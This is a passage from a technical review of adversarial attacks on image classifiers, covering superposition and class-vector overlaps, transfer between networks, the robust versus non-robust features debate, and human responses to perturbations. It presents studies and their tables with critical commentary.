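In two dimensions, three class vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose the true class has the vector (1, 0), the target has (0, 1) and a bystander has (−0.6, 0.8). The attack adds $a$ times (−1, 1), the target vector minus the true vector, to the image's activation. For each unit of $a$, the true logit falls by 1 and the target logit rises by 1, but the bystander's logit rises by 1.4. Of that increase, 0.8 comes from the bystander's overlap with the target and 0.6 comes from its pointing partly away from the true class.

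| Step size $a$ | True logit | Target logit | Bystander logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.44 | True class |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.26 | Target |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Target |
| 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.80 | Tie |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 2.36 | Bystander |

The classifier predicts the target class for $a$ between 0.4 and 1.6, and the bystander class beyond 1.6. A larger perturbation in this direction can therefore miss its target, although the image stays misclassified. An attacker with a large budget can avoid this by stopping early, unless the attack always uses its full budget.

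The outcome also depends on the step's direction. A step along (0, 1) promotes the target without changing the true logit. The target logit becomes the largest at $a = 0.8$ and remains so, because the bystander logit rises only 0.8 times as fast. A step along (−1, 0) suppresses the true class without changing the target logit, but it also raises the bystander logit, so the target logit is the largest only between $a = 0.8$ and about 1.07. The combined step crosses the boundary at a length of 0.57, compared with 0.8 for the other two, so it is best for a small budget. Pure promotion is safer for a large one.

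Stevinson and colleagues note this limit of their result. It maximises the gap between one pair of classes, while a targeted attack must beat every class. In a real network, an analyst can look for bystanders with $r_c$ greater than $r_t$. For a step of $a(w_t - w_y)$, such a class overtakes the target at

$$a = \frac{z_t - z_c}{r_c - r_t}$$

where the logits are those of the clean image. In the example, this is 0.64/0.4, or 1.6.

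### Tests on an artificial task

To test the theory, Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into fewer hidden dimensions than there are classes. Because the correct label can be recalculated after each attack, they counted only perturbations that changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

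Untargeted PGD attacks with an $L_2$ budget, run on five networks of each size, produced perturbations close to the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about 0. Adding a ReLU and learned constants at the output gave the same results for the two larger sizes. In a separate test on the largest network, the similarity was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates gradients by trying small changes, and 0.55 for the Square attack.

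This agreement is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network, including one whose class vectors are all at right angles, and PGD follows the same gradients from which the formula is derived. The high similarity mainly confirms that the attacks concentrated on one rival class, as expected from the weights in the cross-entropy loss. Shi and colleagues likewise say that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

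Removing the superposition provides more relevant evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned class vectors at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
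| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The errors with one class per dimension need not contradict the 1,000 failed attacks, because the network may have already made those errors on clean inputs, or the perturbation may have changed the correct answer. A bigger problem is that adding classes also adds rivals and probably brings the two largest sums closer together, so superposition isn't the only thing that changes along each row. Shi and colleagues point out that the zero-attack test also changes the width relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't show what would happen with the same width and classes but less overlap.

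In a test more specific to the geometry, the researchers kept one class vector at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as expected when the overlap is zero.

### Shared geometry and transfer between models

The same theory offers an explanation for why a perturbation made on one network often works on another. Rotating a network's hidden activations together with its class vectors leaves every overlap unchanged, and therefore every best perturbation too. Two networks whose features are arranged in the same way can therefore have the same weaknesses, even if their activations on the same image are very different. Having the same number of dimensions isn't enough, because the features can still be arranged differently. For example, in two dimensions, with the true class at (1, 0) and the target at (0,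 1), a third class at (0.71, 0.71) has $r_c = 0$, while one at (0.71, −0.71) has $r_c = -1.4$.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attacks might transfer if correlations in the data largely determine how features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three versions of the artificial task and comparing all 45 pairs within each version. In the "ring" version, classes next to each other in a circular order tended to be active together.

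| Relationship between the inputs | Similarity of the class overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

This strongly supports the link in small networks, but networks with similar geometry also compute similar functions, which may be enough for transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that if two networks give the same output for every input, any perturbation of the input affects both equally, even if their internal geometries differ. In the two-dimensional example, halving the first activation and doubling the first weight of every class leaves the logits unchanged but raises the bystander's overlap with the difference from 1.4 to 3.2. Transfer therefore doesn't require similar overlaps between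 class vectors.

Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Image perturbations lost little or none of their effect on networks other than those used to make them, but perturbations added directly to a hidden layer mostly failed. The networks could still share the same geometry, because if one network's features are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between features are the same but a hidden-layer perturbation made for one network points the wrong way in the other.

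Other studies of real classifiers are also compatible with several explanations. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) compared versions of one network saved as it learned new classes. Adversarial perturbations transferred better to the final version from versions with more similar activations, by a measure that ignores rotation, but also from versions with more similar weights.

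Adversarially trained networks are harder to explain with the theory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary PGD attacks transferred better among such networks than between pairs that included a normally trained one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained networks produced more transferable attacks, and attributed this to their reliance on the same meaningful parts of the image. If adversarial training reduces superposition, as it does in toy models, then attacks transfer best between networks that should have less interference. Shared useful features seem to explain transfer between these networks better than shared interference does.

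### Side effects in image classifiers

To test the predictions on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer just before the last layer of a 12-layer vision transformer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the widths were 2, 3, 5 and 10. For each successful attack they calculated the overlaps $r_c$ and compared them with

$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c(x) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient at the clean image gives an estimate of how much the perturbation changes each logit. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes was calculated across the bystander classes, which are all classes except the true and target ones. Those two were excluded because their changes follow from the attack's objective. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect this correlation.

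In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", in line with the overlaps. Averaged over the attacks, the correlation was 0.89 at width 2, 0.81 at width 3, 0.59 at width 5 and 0.16 at width 10. The trend was the same in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

Some correlation would arise even if the bystanders' geometry had no effect on the attack. To favour the target over the true class, an attack must move the hidden activations in a direction within 90 degrees of $w_t - w_y$. For random directions within this range, a formula from Gupta and colleagues gives an average cosine with $w_t - w_y$ of 0.64 in 2 dimensions and 0.26 in 10. If the bystanders' vectors are spread evenly, the expected correlation roughly equals this average cosine, which is the baseline in the last row.

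| Correlation for bystanders | CIFAR-10, width 2 | CIFAR-10, width 10 | CIFAR-100, width 20 | CIFAR-100, width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Random direction that favours the target | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Part of the fall on CIFAR-10 is therefore an effect of the number of dimensions. The MLP-Mixer result at width 2 is barely above the baseline. The evidence from CIFAR-100 is stronger because every correlation is at least about twice the baseline. This baseline is only approximate, since real class vectors may be unevenly spread or use fewer dimensions than are available. Measuring the correlation for random hidden movements in the same networks would give a more reliable comparison.

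We would also expect low correlations at width 10 if the classes spread out evenly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, with long training, class vectors approach equal lengths and equal angles between them. Every bystander then overlaps equally with the target and the true class, so $r_c$ is zero and there is no side effect to predict. This arrangement needs nine dimensions for ten classes, so it fits at width 10 but not at width 5. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) describes attacks on such networks as making the activations leap from one class's average to another's.

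Side effects can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without one on CIFAR-10, using different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The random baseline would rise only from 0.15 to 0.34, so the drop in dimensions alone doesn't explain most of the increase.

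The class overlaps were similar between networks trained with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, their correlation was 0.99 at width 2 and 0.80 at width 10, and similar classes such as cat and dog were close together. This consistency disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. The fine-tuned network made almost no errors, and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from seed to seed. The researchers suggest that the consistent geometry reflects which classes a network finds hard to tell apart. An analyst should therefore recalculate the overlaps for each network.

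### Interference and overall vulnerability

The overlaps help predict which bystander classes an attack will affect, but they don't explain how vulnerable these image classifiers are. The table gives results for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 2/255. Interference is the average absolute cosine between class vectors. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the attack, calculated from the accuracies in the two columns before it.

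| Width | Interference | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct images turned into errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

Interference fell by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8%, and the attack caused errors on a slightly larger share of the images that the model had classified correctly. In the artificial task, reducing superposition had made almost every attack fail.

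Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue against another explanation, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, much as clean accuracy did, but accuracy under attack did not. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. But the same numbers are also evidence against interference in the last layer being the main cause.

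Interference could still matter more than the table suggests, for two reasons. The perturbation budget may have been too large to reveal differences between widths, since at every width it caused errors on at least 80% of the images the model had classified correctly. A smaller budget would be a more sensitive test. Interference could also occur in earlier layers, which the narrow layer doesn't directly constrain. Gorton and Lewis argue that each layer can pass its unwanted activations to the next, where they cause more interference.

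Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. They say it may be a secondary cause when a network has plenty of capacity.

### Changing the amount of superposition

To test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, researchers can vary it in toy models by changing how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it, then attacked the features with perturbations limited to 10% of the average input length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The geometry predicts roughly this relationship. If $k$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squares of one direction's overlaps with all of them, including itself, add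 up to $k/m$. The largest change an attack can make to one linear reading is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{k/m}$, and the squared error it causes is proportional to $k/m$.

Gorton and Lewis extended this to stronger attacks, using 100 features in 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing sparsity also changes the data used to measure robustness, but they argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to the attack.

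In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the example examined, average interference was about half that of the normally trained network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Together with the dip, this suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, as the overlap formula implies.

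Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training has its effect because the network drops features that small perturbations can easily disrupt. Elimadi made 30 of 100 features strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the normally trained network kept every feature at the two highest levels. However, the design nearly guaranteed this result. At the highest sparsity, the attack's budget was about 0.9 and no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so the attack could erase or imitate any weak feature.

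The evidence from real networks is indirect and partly contradictory. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also counted active features in the last stage of the network, and found an average of 126 for clean images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after PGD. PGD must therefore have activated many more features than it switched off, which fits the idea that attacks work through interference. However, they did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size.

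Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure, the effective number of features, which they calculated from how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training doubled this number in some two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% in some ten-class ones. In ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. They conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to gain features that help defend against attacks, while networks without it lose features.

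Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder finds the features, so neither measures interference directly. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary. To find out, researchers would have to change the overlaps inside a trained classifier and measure its robustness again, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to make that change.

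## Whether the altered features are real patterns or quirks of the model

The overlap formula predicts which logits an attack will move, and it works equally well for meaningful and meaningless features. A perturbation that promotes "dog" may add a pattern that dogs have in ordinary photographs, or it may exploit a quirk of one network's weights, such as interference between features. The difference affects how to interpret a region or unit score and whether retraining the network would remove the weakness.

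### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attach numbers to their definitions of useful and robust features. They scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, it is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

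where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

If the feature is linear, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, suppose the budget is 0.03 and two features each have an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.5 on clean images. If the first feature's absolute weights add up to 5, its average falls to 0.35 under attack, so it is robust. If the second's add up to 30, its average falls to −0.4, so it is not robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, because both help predict the label on clean images. Under this definition, a pattern is real if it predicts the label in the data, whether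 or not people can see it.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether attacks alter such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features were meant to predict the correct classes. They trained an ordinary network, picked a target class for each training image, and perturbed the image slightly so that the network classified it as the target. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

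One version used a random target for each image, while the other used a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Suppose the fixed rule relabels cats as "dog" and dogs as "horse". Each training image labelled "dog" then has the shape of a cat and, if the hypothesis is right, a faint pattern that real dogs also have. A network that learns the shapes will call clean dogs "horse", while one that learns the faint patterns will call them "dog". Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 43.7% means that the new network often relied on the faint pattern even though the shape led to a wrong label. With random targets,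 the shape is almost unrelated to the label, which helps explain the higher accuracy.

The experiment therefore gives more information about promotion than a rise in a logit does. It shows that the attack added something to the cat picture that helps a different network recognise real dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images, as we would expect if those architectures and the first network rely on similar patterns.

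### Leakage and distillation

One objection is that the perturbations may also carry traces of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, because the attack pushes every image slightly towards its new label. A network could learn this weak correlation and then use the feature to classify every clean image correctly. If the cat and dog labels are swapped instead, the agreement only rises from −1 to −0.9, so a network would still learn to associate the feature with the wrong class.

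Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. The 23.5% figure is a lower bound on the effect, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower than the random-target result.

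*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% on the test set. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of the digits. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

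Engstrom and colleagues reply that distilling features is what they claim happens. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, the new network learns that green suggests frogs, which is partly true. If the first network had relied on quirks, the new one would have copied them and failed on clean test images. The two experiments also differ, because Wallace kept images that the first network already misclassified. In the fixed-target set, the original class alone decides the target class, so most of the evidence for the target class has to come from the perturbation.

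### Perturbations that carry no shared pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that work on one network and almost no other. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class. The second keeps the predictions of ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the true class, so it penalises any pattern that would also raise their scores for the target. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

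| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling experiment: answers with the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Relabelling experiment: answers with the shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows come from networks trained on fixed-target images. The shifted class is the wrong label that the rule assigned to each original class. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels and learned almost nothing else. An attack can therefore promote a target class in one network without adding any pattern that helps other networks recognise that class.

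Even with ordinary PGD, the new network followed the visible shape more often than the hidden pattern. Under a different norm, with an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, it followed the hidden pattern more often, predicting the true class 33.2% of the time and the shifted one 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their own fixed-target set also favoured the hidden pattern. Which cue is easier to learn seems to depend on the attack, but accuracy was above chance in all these cases.

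Nakkiran also showed that quirks can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

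Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on every real image but not on perturbed ones, so every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows some odd cases, such as a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one. But they point out that an attack would flip only the useless part of such a mixture, and a network trained on the resulting images would fail on clean ones. Their case therefore depends more on the experiment than on the definition.

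The two sides nearly agree on the main point. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but maintain that fixing bugs won't make a network robust while it still relies on fragile patterns that predict the label. Nakkiran accepts that standard PGD finds such patterns.

### Usefulness without labels, and entangled features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They built a dataset of mainly non-robust features by adjusting unrelated images until an ordinary network's final activations matched those for a real image. Doing the same with an adversarially trained network produced a dataset of mainly robust features. They then trained new networks on each dataset, both with labels and with three methods that don't need labels. Contrastive learning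 matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise.

To score each method, they trained a linear classifier on the learned activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

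Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training data to trigger a label. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because networks trained on relabelled images can classify clean test images. Those images must therefore contain non-robust features, whereas they wouldn't contain a planted trigger. Li and colleagues' results do show that these features are much less useful to a network that isn't learning to predict labels, so a perturbation that promotes "dog" in a supervised classifier may do little to a network trained another way.

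A non-robust feature could also respond to a small part of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* calls such features entangled with robust ones, and distinguishes them from features that respond to unrelated artefacts in the dataset. To test for entanglement, the researchers trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the non-robust features responded to unrelated artefacts, accuracy should be at chance, or below chance for networks trained with fixed targets.

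| | Chance | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover test images rebuilt with networks of different robustness. The fixed-target column is more reliable because it controls for leakage, and its evidence is good on ImageNet but slight on CIFAR-10.

The test also depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, which later work disputes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that networks trained normally on such images have a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and that attacks on these networks mostly exploit non-robust features. The paper attributes this to robust features being partly built from useful non-robust ones, so that a network can learn the non-robust parts alone.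 That explanation supports entanglement, but if the rebuilt images also contain non-robust features unrelated to the robust ones, those features could have raised the accuracies in the table.

### Sorting adversarial examples by the features they use

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, offers a way to tell feature-based examples from bugs one image at a time. The researchers trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one but from different random starts, and averaged their output probabilities to get $\tilde{f}$. The score for a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

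$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\tilde{f}(x) \,\|\, \tilde{f}(x')\right)}{d_{y,t}}$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, and $d_{y,t}$ is its average value between clean images of the true class and clean images of the target class. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing a cat with a real dog would. If the attack changes the outputs by 0.06 and the average for cats and dogs is 0.8, the score is 0.075, and the example is probably a bug.

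The table shows the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under targeted PGD with 100 steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method of training a model towards weights where small changes don't raise the loss much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
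| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploited bugs, while stronger ones almost always changed features that the other networks share. An attack could still exploit the bugs at 8/255, but PGD keeps perturbing the image after it is first misclassified, and so changes shared features as well. The budget therefore affects both how much promotion an analyst measures and what kind.

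SAM cut the share of bugs at small perturbation budgets by roughly half or more, but it didn't make the shared features harder to change. The average $L_\infty$ perturbation needed to alter them was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

Two further checks support the sorting. First, the researchers altered attacked images with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the original class. Second, they repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets and got 33.4% with ordinary PGD and 7.8% with Nakkiran's method.

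All five networks share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, so the score would count a quirk common to all of them as a feature of the data. The score also doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression, since removing evidence for "cat" changes the other networks' outputs just as adding evidence for "dog" does. Recording how each logit changes on the other networks would separate the two.

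### Patterns that hold only in one dataset or one image

Relabelling also works on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target version on five sets of small images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used one architecture, a wide ResNet, and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did better than chance on all five sets. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on the tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

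Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks, which use all features, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast and other corruptions.

| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
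| Retinal scans, original | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features thus seem to help on images like those in the training set and hurt on corrupted ones, although adversarial training changes more about a network than which features it uses. Goh's leakage objection applies to the relabelling results, because the targets were random, with no fixed-target control. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels. Still, the comparison shows why a pattern that predicts the label isn't necessarily medically meaningful, since it may be a real regularity of one dataset that disappears when the images change.

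A feature that helps on average can also mislead on a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 2,140 clean ImageNet photographs out of 50,000 (4.28%) that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. The reverse was true of 5,002. Removing fine detail let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of the 2,140 correctly. But when the researchers transplanted the fine detail from one of these photographs onto another picture, the second picture received the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs.

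Zhang and colleagues conclude that the misleading detail works only in combination with its original image, but their evidence is incomplete. They selected photographs that the network had got wrong, so almost any alteration would correct some of them. They also counted only changes of label, and the transplanted detail could have raised the wrong class's score without making it the highest. Even so, their result is a reason not to judge a promoted pattern by cutting it out and measuring its effect in other images.

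### People as an independent test

If a perturbation also shifts people's judgements towards the target class, it can't depend only on the quirks of one network. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with perturbations made using several networks together. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each altered image briefly and chose between the true class and the target class. They made more errors on these images than on control images with the same perturbation upside down. But the perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is a lot, and it may simply have hidden part of the object.

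A later experiment is better evidence for promotion. In it, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, at perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 steps. For example, one version might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. People were asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices matched the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Erasing the true class alone would not produce this result, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class they were asked about.

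The effect on people was small. At a budget of 2 steps, they chose the matching version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reached a more negative conclusion using "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or noise that a network confidently assigns to a class. Zhou and Firestone had earlier reported that about 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the average person had chosen the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected by chance with 48 labels.

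In their own first experiment, people chose among four labels for each of ten images. They agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time, close to the chance level of 25%, when all the labels suited some visible feature of the image. For example, the network labelled one image with a bright orange curve "volcano", but the curve could also suggest a table lamp. For noise-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance. Results for images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were similar to those of the first experiment, with agreement above chance when the other labels were random but slightly below it when they all suited the image.

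These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Dujmović and colleagues asked people to identify a class from the pattern alone, while Veerabadran and colleagues measured a slight preference between two versions of the same photograph. A pattern can shift a comparison by a few points without being enough to name an object. Dujmović and colleagues also picked competing labels that seemed to fit, which makes low agreement more likely. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations on several networks at once, which favours shared patterns, so the shift may not occur with perturbations made on a single network.

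When people respond to a perturbation, that is good evidence that it contains something beyond the quirks of a single network. A lack of response is much weaker evidence that it contains only quirks, because a pattern can predict labels in the data without being visible to people.

### Reading a promotion or suppression map

An analyst can check whether a map shows real patterns or quirks of one model by recomputing the region scores on other networks, using the same clean and attacked images. These networks should start from different random weights and preferably have different architectures. If two regions score equally on the attacked network, and the logits of all the networks are on a similar scale, the region that scores higher on the other networks is more likely to contain a real pattern.

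| | Promotion on the attacked network | Average promotion on four others |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Region B | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Region A contains a pattern that the other networks also use as evidence for the target, so it makes sense to identify the pattern and find where it occurs in the training data. Retraining from a new random start probably won't remove this weakness. In region B, the attack exploits a quirk of this network. Retraining might well remove that quirk, though it could introduce others, and calling the pattern something like "fur" would be misleading.

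The same check works for suppression. If the true class's logit falls on every network, the attack has damaged evidence that they all use. If that evidence is entangled with a recognisable part of the object, a defence that makes the network ignore the evidence will probably also lower accuracy on clean images. If the networks all learned from the same dataset, the analyst can't tell from their agreement whether the evidence is a property of the object or an artefact of how the images were collected. Telling these apart requires networks trained on images from another source.

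## Why measured accuracy can rise as the perturbation grows

If robust accuracy rises with the perturbation budget, the attack has missed successful perturbations, so any scores based on that attack are suspect too.

### Why the true curve can't rise

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a network classifies correctly both before any change and under every perturbation within the budget. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the set of those images. For any two budgets $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$,

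$$\{\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon_1\} \subseteq \{\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon_2\}$$

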